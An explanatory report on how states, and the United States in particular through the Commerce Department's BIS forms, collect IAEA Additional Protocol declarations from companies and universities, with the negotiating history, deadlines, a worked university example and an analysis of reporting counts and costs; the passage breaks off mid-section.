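# How states collect nuclear declarations from companies and universities under the IAEA Additional Protocol

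## What the Additional Protocol asks for and why governments must ask industry

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its safeguards, a state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

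An Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state adds to its safeguards agreement. It requires the state to let inspectors into more places and to declare work that involves no nuclear material, such as research on uranium enrichment (raising the share of the isotope that fissions most readily) or the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. As of 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). Companies and universities do much of the work that these states have to declare, and a government often has no record of it until it asks them.

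### What Iraq did not have to declare

Before 1991, safeguards focused on tracking nuclear material. Under the standard agreement (INFCIRC/153), inspectors had routine access only to agreed "strategic points" inside facilities that the state had declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, describes how Iraq exploited this. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council learned that Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested enrichment equipment elsewhere on the same site, with some of this work done in buildings next to those the IAEA was visiting.

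Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it had no duty to declare several other parts of its programme. Its workshops machined magnet poles and made centrifuge components with no uranium present. A plant at Al Qaim produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate, which was still too impure for the accounting rules to apply. Iraq did not have to declare large facilities under construction until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and the foreign firms that sold it enrichment equipment did not have to tell the IAEA. The agency could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but governments saw that as a confrontation, and the IAEA's head needed a compelling case before asking for one.

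Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if everything in it is accounted for, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. INFCIRC/153 covered both on paper, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that in practice the IAEA put almost all its effort into correctness. Completeness is much harder to check, because an inspector can compare a list with the contents of a store room but has no list of what the state left off. The protocol addresses this problem indirectly. Research usually comes before an enrichment plant, specialised factories make its equipment, and mines supply its uranium. A state that declares all of these gives the IAEA several accounts of one programme to compare with each other and with outside information.

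### Who holds the information

Japan's protocol, signed in Vienna in December 1998, repeats the model wording with the country's name filled in. The core of the English text, published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) as *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Government of Japan*, is Article 2, which lists the information the declaration must contain, and very different people hold that information.

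State-backed research is the easiest for a government to trace. The government must give a general description and the location of fuel cycle research that does not involve nuclear material and is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. (Research that uses nuclear material already falls under the older agreement.) This covers national laboratories, but also a university group on a ministry grant or a company under government contract. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the same *Review*, the United Kingdom read the clause as covering all research linked in any way to the state, and the chairman of the negotiating committee agreed. The clause covers such work "anywhere", without limiting it to the country, so on its face it includes projects that a government funds abroad.

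Operators of nuclear facilities know their own sites. For each site, the state must supply a map and a general description of every building, including its use and, if that leaves doubt, its contents. Tuwaitha illustrates why the descriptions must cover every building. A site is the area that the state marks out in the design information for a facility, together with services on the same ground, such as waste stores. For a university with a research reactor, the site boundary therefore determines how many campus buildings must be described.

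The Protocol covers manufacturers through Annex I, a list of fifteen activities. About half concern enrichment equipment, including centrifuge rotor tubes and diffusion membranes. The rest include making zirconium tubes, reactor control rods and flasks for used fuel. Some entries depend on measurements that only the maker is likely to have. For example, graphite for reactor use counts if its impurities are below 5 parts per million of boron equivalent and its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre.

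The state declares the "scale of operations" of each factory, a phrase that came out of a dispute over commercial secrets. Earlier drafts required annual production and capacity. Belgium warned that firms would be reluctant to release output figures. The United States replied that a large gap between capacity and output could point to hidden work, and Germany thought orders of magnitude would be enough. The negotiators settled on the vaguer phrase, and Rosenthal and colleagues found no discussion in the records of what it meant. The negotiators also dropped beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which have both weapons and ordinary uses, although the IAEA's staff objected that these materials were useful indicators. The chairman encouraged states to volunteer the information anyway.

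Mining companies hold the information for the next part of the declaration. The state declares where its uranium mines and its uranium and thorium concentration plants are, whether they are operating, how much they could produce in a year and how much the country as a whole did produce. It must give the production figure for a single mine only if the IAEA asks. The state must also declare stocks of uranium or thorium at an early stage of processing, at any place with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. This applies "whether in nuclear or non-nuclear use", so a respondent may be a firm that does not think of itself as nuclear.

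Exporters of equipment on a second list, Annex II, must report what they ship, how much, when, and where in the receiving country it will be used. The importing state only has to confirm a delivery when the IAEA asks. The last large item is the government's own general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the proper authorities have approved them. Early drafts also covered private companies' plans, but the IAEA's staff removed that requirement before the committee first met.

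### "Shall provide" and "every reasonable effort"

For all of the above, the government "shall provide the Agency with a declaration". Under a separate paragraph, it "shall make every reasonable effort to provide" information about research without state backing. This duty is weaker and, for research, covers only work on enrichment, on reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium and uranium from used fuel) and on the processing of intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. The same weaker duty applies when the IAEA asks about activities close to a site that might be connected with it, and who is carrying them out.

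Germany did the most to bring this about. In December 1995 it told the IAEA's Board that "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science" planned and paid for nuclear research, and that most of them did not have to register with the state or get a licence. Japan added that governments usually could not get such information from private firms or guarantee that it was correct. The United States and most other speakers opposed a separate, softer clause for private research, and Mexico warned of loopholes. The chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it implied "a very serious effort".

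The protocol does not cover privately funded research on reactor design, fuel fabrication or uranium conversion if it involves no nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues list these omissions among the effects of the constitutional concerns. For the three sensitive fields, it is harder to judge how much information is lost, because the text sets no standard for how hard a government must try. A government could say it had made an effort whether it wrote to every likely laboratory or just put a notice on a website, though the negotiating record supports the first approach.

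The softer duty, however, covers only part of the private sector. A privately owned centrifuge factory, mine or exporter falls under "shall provide", so the government must give the IAEA the required information even if the company is unwilling to hand it over.

Both research clauses depend on the definition in Article 18. Research counts if it is "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of one of seven things:

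- conversion of nuclear material
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities (assemblies for studying chain reactions)
- reprocessing
- processing of the waste described above, other than repackaging or conditioning it for storage or disposal without separating elements

The definition leaves out "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as work on industrial radioisotopes, on medical, hydrological and agricultural applications, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance. This excludes most university physics and nearly all nuclear medicine. There is no minimum budget, staff or scale, so a doctoral project on a new separation process can count just as a national programme can. The researcher, who may never have heard of the protocol, is likely to be the first person who has to decide when, for example, a study of how uranium compounds behave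 in a solvent stops being basic chemistry and becomes process development.

### Deadlines, visits and secrets

Article 3 gives the state 180 days from the protocol's entry into force to send its first declaration, which must include private research. Updates are due by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, and a state with nothing new to declare must say so. The state must declare exports of listed equipment every quarter, within sixty days of the quarter's end, and confirm imports within sixty days of a request. It must also declare further processing of waste covered by the protocol 180 days before the work starts, so the government needs to know early who is planning such work.

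After a state submits its declaration, the IAEA may make visits to check it, which the protocol calls complementary access. Under Article 4 the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information, but it can visit sites, mines and material stores selectively to assure itself that nothing is undeclared. It can visit a factory or laboratory outside a site only to resolve an inconsistency or a question about the declaration's correctness or completeness, and it must normally let the state explain first. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting, and less in exceptional circumstances.

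Managed access is one way to protect a company's commercially sensitive information. The state can arrange with the IAEA to keep that information out of inspectors' sight, provided they can still do what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. States can also use managed access for safety or physical security, or to protect information that would help others build weapons. It limits only what inspectors see during the visit, and Rosenthal and colleagues are firm that it does not reduce what the state must declare about the location.

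The other protection is Article 15, under which the IAEA must maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The Board approves and reviews the regime, which must include rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches. Some governments had wanted more. South Korea proposed an independent commission of states to oversee enforcement, and Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws. The IAEA's staff argued for leaving the practical measures out of the treaty so that they could keep improving them. Article 15 binds only the IAEA, so domestic law governs how a ministry protects a company's report before it becomes part of a declaration.

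The IAEA's own conclusions give a rough indication of how well these arrangements secure complete declarations. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. A protocol in force gives the agency the means to look for omissions, but evidently it doesn't always let the agency settle the question quickly.

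### Why each state needs its own law

No company or university is a party to the protocol, so if a graphite manufacturer ignores a letter from its ministry, the state is in breach. Several governments saw this difficulty during the negotiations and tried to make the duty to declare subject to national law. The IAEA's staff answered that this would leave a state free to nullify the protocol through its own legislation, and the committee rejected the change. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that states cannot cite their legislation as a reason to withhold information and are responsible for passing whatever laws they need.

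A state first needs the legal power to demand reports from people whom nuclear regulation never covered. Germany persuaded the committee that existing safety and environmental rules were not always enough. The state must also identify who has to report, which is simple for licensed reactors but much harder for a machine shop or a chemistry department. Finally, it needs a body to receive the reports. In the United States, many companies send forms to the Commerce Department. In the European Union, governments and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) divide the declarations between them under the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998).

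A government that waits until entry into force to write its rules has only 180 days to pass them, identify respondents, collect reports and compile the result. It has even less time to adjust if the Board amends the annexes, because an amendment takes effect four months after adoption, without separate consent from each state.

States also differ in how much of this they had to accept. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Rosenthal and colleagues find at most an ambiguous duty to conclude a protocol as well, but a non-nuclear-weapon state that concludes one must accept every measure in the model. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. It defines these as states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards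 Agreements* names them as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each chooses which measures to accept. Their protocols and India's "vary significantly" from the model, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI, 2021).

The nuclear-weapon states volunteered partly because other states made it a condition. Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, did not want to carry burdens that the nuclear powers escaped, and the committee's chairman spoke of "a certain degree of parallelism" between the two groups. When the Board met to approve the model in May 1997, France and Britain offered measures tied to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China offered the same, but without complementary access. The United States went furthest. President Clinton wrote that it would accept the entire protocol and make it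 legally binding, except where information or places of "direct national security significance" were involved. American companies and universities would therefore have to answer much the same questions as Japanese or German ones, even though no treaty obliged their government to accept the protocol.

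## United States: what a company or university must report to the Commerce Department

The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 and took more than ten years to bring it into force. The president sent the text to the Senate nearly four years after the signing, and the Senate consented in March 2004 with conditions. The Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which the president signed in December 2006, gave officials the power they needed to make private parties report. Executive Order 13458 of February 2008 then divided the work among several agencies and let the Commerce Department write regulations. On 31 October 2008, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued the rules that most companies and universities follow, the *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008). The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, according to the Nuclear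 Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

One advantage of this slow sequence was that the rules were ready before the 180-day period for the first declaration began. They took effect on the day BIS published them, and anyone already doing reportable work had to report by 1 December 2008. That was five weeks before the protocol entered into force and about seven months before the declaration was due. Respondents had only a month to report, although BIS had published a draft of the rules in July, on which just one of them commented.

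### Which agency a respondent answers to

The regulations, in Parts 781 to 786 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to every person and location in the United States, with two groups of exceptions. "Person" includes individuals, companies, public and private institutions, state governments, and foreign governments with a presence in the country.

One exception covers locations of the Departments of Energy, Defense and State and the Central Intelligence Agency, even if a contractor runs them. A university that operates a national laboratory for the Energy Department therefore does not report that laboratory's work to BIS. The exception does not cover a government building leased to a private organisation that decides for itself what to do there. It also does not cover a professor's work on campus under an Energy Department grant, because the campus is not an Energy Department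 location.

The other exception covers locations under the authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors and nuclear material, or of an "Agreement State", a state that has taken over some of this licensing. These respondents report under the NRC's regulations. BIS and the NRC divide the uranium industry between them. BIS covers mines where the ore comes out as rock, and plants that concentrate it by physical means. The NRC covers chemical concentration plants and in-situ leach mines, where the operator dissolves uranium underground and pumps it up. The NRC also covers stocks of impure uranium and thorium, and exports of the equipment listed in Annex II. BIS included those exports in its draft rule but removed them from the final rule to avoid confusion over which agency was in charge.

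The NRC also handles most "sites" as the protocol defines them, though the United States has few. The building-by-building description applies only around facilities that the IAEA has selected for safeguards from a U.S. list of eligible facilities. The list began with more than 200 facilities, and the IAEA had selected about eighteen by 2008. An American university with a research reactor would therefore have to describe the surrounding buildings only if the IAEA had selected that reactor. Sites use forms AP-A to AP-Q, while everyone else counts as a "location" and uses forms AP-1 to AP-17.

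The executive order gave BIS and the NRC separate groups of respondents, but both groups send their forms to BIS. *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, which BIS prepared in 2023 to justify the forms to the White House budget office, gives two reasons. A presidential directive signed on the same day as the order made Commerce responsible for combining every agency's information into a single declaration. Commerce and the NRC then agreed that BIS would design common forms and receive them on the NRC's behalf. The NRC keeps its legal authority, and BIS does not review the substance of the export reports that pass through its office.

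This arrangement makes confusion about which agency has jurisdiction less likely to cause a reporting mistake. Many campuses hold a licence for radioactive material, and a chemist may not know whether that puts a particular laboratory under the NRC. Either way, the chemist ticks a box about the licence and sends the same form to the same address in Washington. According to the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2024), a defence contractor that has to report must also notify its Defense Department programme manager, so that the department can decide whether to admit IAEA inspectors or apply the national security exclusion.

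### Reports and deadlines

BIS regulations provide for six kinds of report.

| Report | When a respondent owes it | Forms | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Reportable work began last year at a location new to BIS | AP-1, AP-2 and one or more activity forms | 31 January |
| Annual update | Work continued or ended last year, and some information is new | AP-1, AP-2 and one or more activity forms | 31 January |
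| No changes | Work continued and all the information still holds | AP-17 | 31 January |
| Import confirmation | BIS writes because the IAEA has asked about a delivery | AP-1, AP-2, AP-14 | 30 days after notice |
| Supplemental information | BIS writes because the IAEA wants something clarified | AP-1, AP-2, AP-15 | 15 days after notice |
| Amended | The respondent finds an error, the contact details or owner change, or BIS asks for corrections after an IAEA visit | AP-1 and the forms affected | 30 days |

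The most important deadline is 31 January, when reports on the previous calendar year are due. The United States must update its declaration by 15 May, so the government has fifteen weeks to compile the reports, put them through a security review and send the result to Congress. The other deadlines also leave the government time after companies report. Importers have thirty days to confirm an import to BIS, within the sixty days the protocol gives the state. Exporters must report within fifteen days of the end of each quarter, and the government's declaration is due within sixty. A company that plans to process waste on which safeguards have ended must report this 210 days ahead, and the government must declare it 180 days ahead.

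A no-changes report is a single page, but a respondent can use it only if nothing in the last report has changed, including the contact person's name. Otherwise the respondent sends an update, ticking "activity with no changes" for each unchanged project and leaving the rest of that form blank. When all reportable work at a location has stopped, the respondent sends one last update for that location and no further reports.

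The 2008 regulation and the BIS instructions for the forms both contain errors. The regulation's text lists AP-16 as the form to use when nothing has changed, but AP-16 is a continuation sheet. The correct form is AP-17, as the regulation's table of deadlines shows. The instructions give the deadline for supplemental information as fifteen "working days" in one place and fifteen calendar days in another; the regulation requires calendar days.

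A more serious problem is that amended reports generally come too late for the annual declaration to the IAEA. A company that discovers an omission has thirty days to correct it, but in a December 2021 proposal, also titled *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2021), BIS conceded that it generally could not process these corrections in time. Agencies review the material together only once a year, and BIS did not find it practical to send corrections to the IAEA separately afterwards. At best, a correction reaches the IAEA with a later year's declaration, and until then the American government may know that an entry is wrong while the IAEA does not.

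### What goes on the forms

Every report except the no-changes page starts with forms AP-1 and AP-2. A responsible official certifies on AP-1 that the information is "true and complete" to the best of their knowledge. The location's owner, operator or senior management must submit the report, so a university has to report projects that its central administration may know little about. AP-2 gives the location's street address, latitude and longitude, and contacts whom officials can reach at any hour. BIS's *Report Handbook for Locations* rules out post office boxes, answering services and voicemail, because the IAEA may give only a day's notice of a visit.

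Form AP-3 covers research with federal involvement on any of the seven fuel cycle stages in the protocol's definition, from uranium conversion to waste processing, as long as the work involves no nuclear material. The test for federal involvement is the one in the protocol. A respondent fills in one form per project, ticks the fuel cycle stage and the level of development (from theoretical analysis to prototype and demonstration), and briefly describes the work and its objective. The form also has space for the federal agency and every other sponsor or collaborator, in the United States or abroad, but not for results.

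AP-4 covers research without federal involvement, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain radioactive waste. The protocol requires only "every reasonable effort" to provide this information, but under the American regulation a respondent "must" submit AP-4, just as it must submit AP-3. Because the scope is so narrow, a start-up that designs a reactor with investors' money and uses no nuclear material does not have to report its research.

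Officials can notice a missing AP-3, which covers federal projects, much more easily than a missing AP-4, which covers private ones. The Energy Department and the NRC have records of the projects they fund. BIS could in principle compare these with the reports, though it considers the records insufficient on their own. BIS told the budget office in 2023 that the government collected no other information on private projects. If a company doesn't know about AP-4, its project goes unreported unless BIS happens to write and ask.

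Form AP-5 covers the fifteen manufacturing activities in Annex I. A maker of zirconium tubes, for example, enters activity code 8, the building, and the approximate output of the past year in items or kilograms. The respondent gives exact numbers below ten and rounds larger ones, so that 15,782 becomes 16,000. This was how the United States interpreted the protocol's vague phrase "scale of operations", and it is more informative than the orders of magnitude that Germany had suggested. The form has no box for capacity, although American negotiators had stressed the value of comparing capacity with output. BIS's 2023 statement, however, lists capacity among the information it collects from manufacturers.

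A university could also have to report some of the fifteen activities. One is the construction of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control. Construction must be reported if the cell has a volume of at least six cubic metres and shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete.

Form AP-6 is for uranium mines and physical concentration plants. The operator enters the type of mine, its status, its annual capacity and its actual production. BIS collects the production figure in advance, in case the IAEA asks for it. Under the 2008 regulation, a mine is "suspended" if it has stopped but could start again, and "closed-down" if it can no longer operate. The current form no longer has a "suspended" option, and "closed-down" covers any idle mine whose owner has not fully decommissioned it. BIS proposed the same change to the regulation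 in 2021, but evidently changed the form first.

### When a respondent is unsure

A respondent who cannot tell whether a project counts may ask BIS for an "activity determination". The request must be in writing and give the date, the organisation's name and address, a contact person, and a description detailed enough for BIS to decide. BIS answers in writing within ten business days, or returns the request and lists what is missing. To get an answer before the January deadline, a respondent needs to write by the middle of the month, preferably earlier. BIS also takes questions by telephone.

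Reporting too much does little harm, so a cautious university could send in the form even if it is unsure whether it must. If BIS finds that nothing in the report was required, it does not process the report, tells the sender why, and keeps only a copy of that explanation.

The procedure helps people who already suspect that the rules apply to them. BIS tried to alert more people with a two-page bulletin, *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), which explicitly mentions colleges and universities. The reliability of a determination also depends on the researcher's written description, because BIS bases its decision on that description and does not have to visit the laboratory.

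### A university group under three sets of facts

For example, a chemistry group might want a better solvent for reprocessing. Operators usually dissolve used fuel in nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent that draws out the uranium and plutonium. The group tests its solvent in a small extraction column, using cerium and other rare-earth metals in place of those two metals. Rare earths are not nuclear material under the regulation, but even depleted uranium is, so a project that used it would fall outside both AP-3 and AP-4.

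The work begins in September 2026 on a grant from the Energy Department. The university has never reported before, so it owes BIS an initial report by 31 January 2027, consisting of AP-1, AP-2 and AP-3. On AP-3 it would enter something like this:

- **Project number and title:** those on the grant
- **Status:** new activity
- **Place:** the chemistry building and the room numbers
- **Dates:** September 2026 to the expected end of the grant
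- **Fuel cycle stage:** reprocessing of nuclear fuel
- **Project level:** experimental
- **Description:** testing a solvent in a laboratory extraction column with rare-earth metals
- **Objective:** cleaner separation of plutonium from other metals in used fuel
- **Federal agency:** the Energy Department, with the nature of its involvement and a contact there
- **Other sponsors and collaborators:** for instance, a French laboratory that supplies the solvent

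The university leaves the reporting code blank because BIS assigns one only after the initial report. If nothing changes during 2027, the university sends AP-17 in January 2028.

Suppose that the grant runs out and a chemical company pays for the same experiments. The university must still report them because reprocessing is one of the three sensitive fields, but it now uses AP-4. The questions are almost identical to those on AP-3, except that there is no section on the federal agency and the university lists the company as a sponsor. The handbook has no instructions for a change of funder, but the university would presumably mark the AP-3 project as ceased and enter the AP-4 project as new. If the company paid only part of the cost and the federal grant continued, the project would stay on AP-3, with the company as a co-sponsor. If the group had been working on fuel fabrication instead,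 the university would no longer have to report the project after the switch to private money.

In the third case, the group stops using the column and measures how strongly the solvent's molecules bind to different metal ions, to understand the chemical bond. This is basic science, so the university doesn't have to report it on any form, whoever funds it. The university still sends one more update for the year in which the reportable work ended.

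The second and third cases differ only slightly. According to the handbook, research becomes reportable when it extends basic knowledge "into a nuclear fuel cycle-related application", and computer modelling can be enough. A student who used the binding measurements in a simulation of a reprocessing plant would probably make the work reportable. The form has a box for "theoretical analysis", although theoretical research is exempt. These are consistent only if the box means theoretical work on a particular process. The group would do well to ask for a determination on the simulation and to state plainly what the model is for.

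### Electronic filing

BIS began collecting declarations on paper forms in 2008, which respondents could post, fax or deliver by hand. By December 2020 the NRC was describing Commerce's Additional Protocol Reporting System as the national database for declarations, but NRC licensees still had to submit theirs on paper.

On 29 December 2021, BIS proposed opening the system to respondents. Those reporting under the BIS rules would have had to register online and appoint an account administrator, who could let colleagues draft and submit reports. NRC licensees could have chosen between the website and paper. BIS was receiving reports and drafting the declaration by hand, and it expected the website to save respondents time and reduce errors, for example by letting them copy entries from earlier reports. The proposal would also have abolished the amended report. Respondents would still have had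 thirty days to tell BIS about mistakes, but would have submitted the corrections as supplemental information.

The comment period closed in February 2022. In August 2023 a notice in the Federal Register described the forms as "submitted electronically or in paper form". According to the supporting statement that followed, however, respondents could type into a PDF but then had to print it and send it in. BIS was still developing the online system and expected to make it available to the public by the end of 2024.

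In July 2026 BIS was still asking respondents, on its *U.S. Additional Protocol* page, to mail their completed forms to Room 4515 of the Commerce Department. The 2021 proposal would have replaced the sections of Part 782 on where to obtain forms and where to send them, but both sections were still in the copy on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website, in late June 2026 (*General Information Regarding Reporting Requirements and Procedures*, 2008). No final rule appears to have followed, so respondents preparing for 31 January 2027 will probably have to use paper again.

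## United States: how many reports arrive, what they cost and how the duty is enforced

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they can require the public to fill in forms, and in each request they must estimate how many people will respond and how long it will take. BIS has no plans to publish what it collects under the protocol, so these filings are the best public evidence of how much reporting goes on. The website omb.report, which republishes the filings, lists six approvals between 2008 and 2023.

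### The forecast and the later counts

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forecast that 129 respondents would spend 3,357 hours a year on the protocol, at a cost of $139,142. The forecast allowed 2,161 hours for reports, 1,153 for hosting two IAEA visits and 43 for answering BIS's checks on compliance. In its 2023 filing BIS counted 63 locations and 11 sites, which had spent about 920 hours. That figure covers only reports, so it is comparable with the 2,161 hours in the forecast rather than the total.

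The U.S. Department of Commerce's allowance of 576 hours per visit was far too high. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not yet hosted a visit under the protocol, so the department used the average from eleven chemical plants inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA then visited two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) locations in 2010. According to BIS's *Additional Protocol to the U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Report Forms* (2014), each visit took three employees two days, or 48 hours in total.

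Reports also took less time than BIS had forecast, mainly because sites sent fewer building forms than expected. Commerce assumed that ten sites would each describe 50 buildings on separate forms, and those 500 forms made up 1,300 of the 2,161 hours forecast. For 2010 the sites sent 23 building forms. The estimate of 500 applied to the first year, since in later years a site has to describe only what has changed.

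The forecast number of respondents was probably too high. It came largely from a survey that asked organisations whether they had done possibly reportable work in the past five years, whereas a report covers one year. The lower number of actual reports is therefore weak evidence that anyone failed to report.

| | 2008 forecast | Reports for 2010 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 119 | 74 | 63 |
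| Sites | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Forms on research with federal involvement | 100 | 46 | 42 |
| Forms on private research | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Forms on manufacturing | 18 | 22 | 17 |
| Forms on hard-rock uranium mines | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| Forms on buildings | 500 | 23 | 74 |
| Forms on exports | 1 | 169 | 0 |
| Hours for reports, as published | 2,161 | 731 | 920 |
| Hours with the site figures corrected | 2,161 | about 655 | about 627 |

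The count of 63 locations may be a little low because it is based on contact forms, and a location with nothing new to declare sends only the one-page no-changes report. Eleven of those reports seem to have come from locations not among the 63, which would bring the total closer to the "approximately 100" respondents that BIS mentions elsewhere.

### The same numbers for different years

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the later count to reports for 2022. But in its 2021 proposal, BIS gave the same numbers for 2019: 115 forms from Commerce locations, 85 from NRC locations and 108 from sites. It had also used the same numbers, form by form, for 2016.

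This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because research projects end, mines change status and contact people leave, so some of the counts should have changed in six years. BIS seems to have reused an old table and changed the year. If so, the 2023 filing is not evidence about 2022, and the series can't show whether reporting rose or fell after 2016. The numbers may still be a fair picture of one year in the mid-2010s, and this section uses them that way below.

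BIS also miscalculates the hours for sites in its filings by counting 360 minutes for each building form. The two sites that estimated the time before 2008 gave 180 and 132 minutes, an average of 156, and the 2008 forecast adds up only with that average. BIS appears to have copied the column of times from the table for locations, where the third line is a research form that takes 360 minutes. In a smaller error, the table for sites lists 3,293 minutes for eleven contact forms, which at 48.6 minutes each should total 535.

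Correcting both mistakes reduces the sites' share from 530 hours to about 237 and the total from 920 to about 627. The 2014 filing has the same error in the building forms, and correcting it reduces that filing's total from 731 hours to about 655. The apparent rise in hours between the two filings therefore disappears.

The export figures are harder to explain. Commerce forecast one export form, but 169 arrived for 2010. The later count includes none, although exporters still had to report every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) most likely left them out. That might also explain why its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), a Federal Register notice, gives the number of respondents as 549. BIS probably meant forms, as it counted 488 of them for 2010. The later tables contain only 308 forms. The other 241 could plausibly be a year's export forms, but BIS doesn't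 say where the 549 comes from.

None of this seems to have delayed approval. The budget office accepted the filings of 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023 "without change", and BIS received no public comments in 2014 or 2023. The approvals come about three years apart, so another is due around the end of 2026. BIS does not appear to have published a notice for it as of early December. If that notice repeats the form counts of 115, 85 and 108 for a fourth time, BIS will have published no new count for a decade.

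### What reporting costs

The Commerce table lists 37 contact forms and a total of 269.5 hours, or about seven hours per location. Thirty forms on federally supported research (AP-3), at six hours each, account for 180 of those hours, making research the main burden on the respondents that BIS regulates. A manufacturing form takes a little over two hours and a mining form about an hour and a quarter.

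All of these time estimates are old, and few companies supplied them. Before 2008 Commerce sent draft forms to nine companies and organisations and asked how long they would take to complete, including time for lawyers and managers. Seven replied. Only two estimates covered the research form, one of four hours and the other of eight, so the 269.5 hours could as easily be 210 or 330. Estimates for whole reports varied much more. One company expected to need 45 minutes for three forms, while the estimate for a large site was 195 hours for at least 75 buildings.

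In the 2021 proposal, BIS put the respondents' total cost at $42,729 a year, or about $427 each. It valued their time at the pay of a mid-level federal employee plus 20 percent for overheads, or less than $46 an hour. A professor's or lawyer's time would cost more, but even at $200 an hour, 920 hours would cost all the respondents together $184,000.

In 2023 BIS estimated that the work cost Commerce and the NRC $1,087,203 a year, about 25 times what it cost respondents. Of this, $800,000 was for maintaining and supporting the computer system, which respondents could not yet use to file. The rest paid for one full-time employee at the NRC and two half-time employees at Commerce. Even without the computer system, the government's cost was nearly seven times the respondents'. The estimate includes some work on IAEA visits, but nothing for the other agencies that review the declaration.

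The ratio is so high partly because the government needs a system and trained staff even for so few respondents. The respondents' figure also leaves out time spent checking whether there is anything to report, because BIS counts hours only for forms it receives. A university that asks every chemistry and engineering group and finds nothing reportable may spend longer than one that submits a single form.

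Record-keeping adds little to the cost. In 2008 BIS assumed that each respondent's supporting papers would take up 1.5 square feet of office space, at a total cost of $8,707 a year. It now assumes 25 pages per respondent and a tenth of the space, at a total cost of $675 a year.

### One form for all private research

The later count includes only one form on research without federal involvement, which came from a Commerce location. NRC locations and sites sent none. That is surprisingly few for a country with so many universities and nuclear companies, and the government has no records of its own to check the count against.

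There may be very little private fuel cycle research. The work is expensive, the Energy Department pays for much of it, and any federal involvement moves a project to the other form. This explanation is consistent with Commerce's forecast of two private research forms in all, made after a mandatory survey that also asked about earlier years. But the survey covered only the organisations that received it, so it might have missed the same laboratories that fail to report now.

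The definition is also narrow, even within its three fields of enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste. Early work on a new enrichment method may be exempt as basic science, and once the company tries the method on uranium, it no longer reports the work on this form. A private project may therefore be reportable here only for the short period between basic research and the first trial with uranium.

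Or some respondents may not know about the rule. For example, a start-up that tests a separation process on harmless metals does not need a licence and has no grant officer to remind it to report.

The form count alone does not show which of these is right. It may also miss projects that BIS knows about, because a no-changes page could cover a private project that continued unchanged. The number in the table is therefore a minimum for both known projects and all projects.

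BIS could learn more from its own files. It received four private research forms for 2010. If some of those projects disappear from the files without a final update or a switch to the federal form, the respondents have probably stopped reporting.

To find projects that never reported, BIS would need a list from outside the reporting system. It could search patents, papers that acknowledge no federal grant, and investors' announcements, then write to everyone who seems to work in the three fields. If some replies described reportable projects, BIS would know that it had missed them. If most described work with uranium or basic chemistry, the definition would be the main reason for the low number of reports. If the search found hardly anyone, that would suggest that such research is rare. The number of requests for activity determinations, and BIS's answers to them, would also help. The two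 employees at Commerce might need some help with the search, but the list would not have to be long.

On present evidence, scarcity and the narrow definition probably explain most of the gap, since even a mandatory survey led Commerce to expect only two forms. But this judgement is about the typical laboratory, and the IAEA would care most about an unusual one, because a single missed enrichment project would matter more than the average.

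### How BIS looks for respondents

The government's most thorough search for who might be affected was a request for information it published in November 2002, before the rules existed. It got two replies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, expected no significant burden on industry but thought the largest effect would be on research. The Institute said that, to its knowledge, the government had never tabulated such research. USEC, a uranium enrichment company, said it could not yet estimate its costs.

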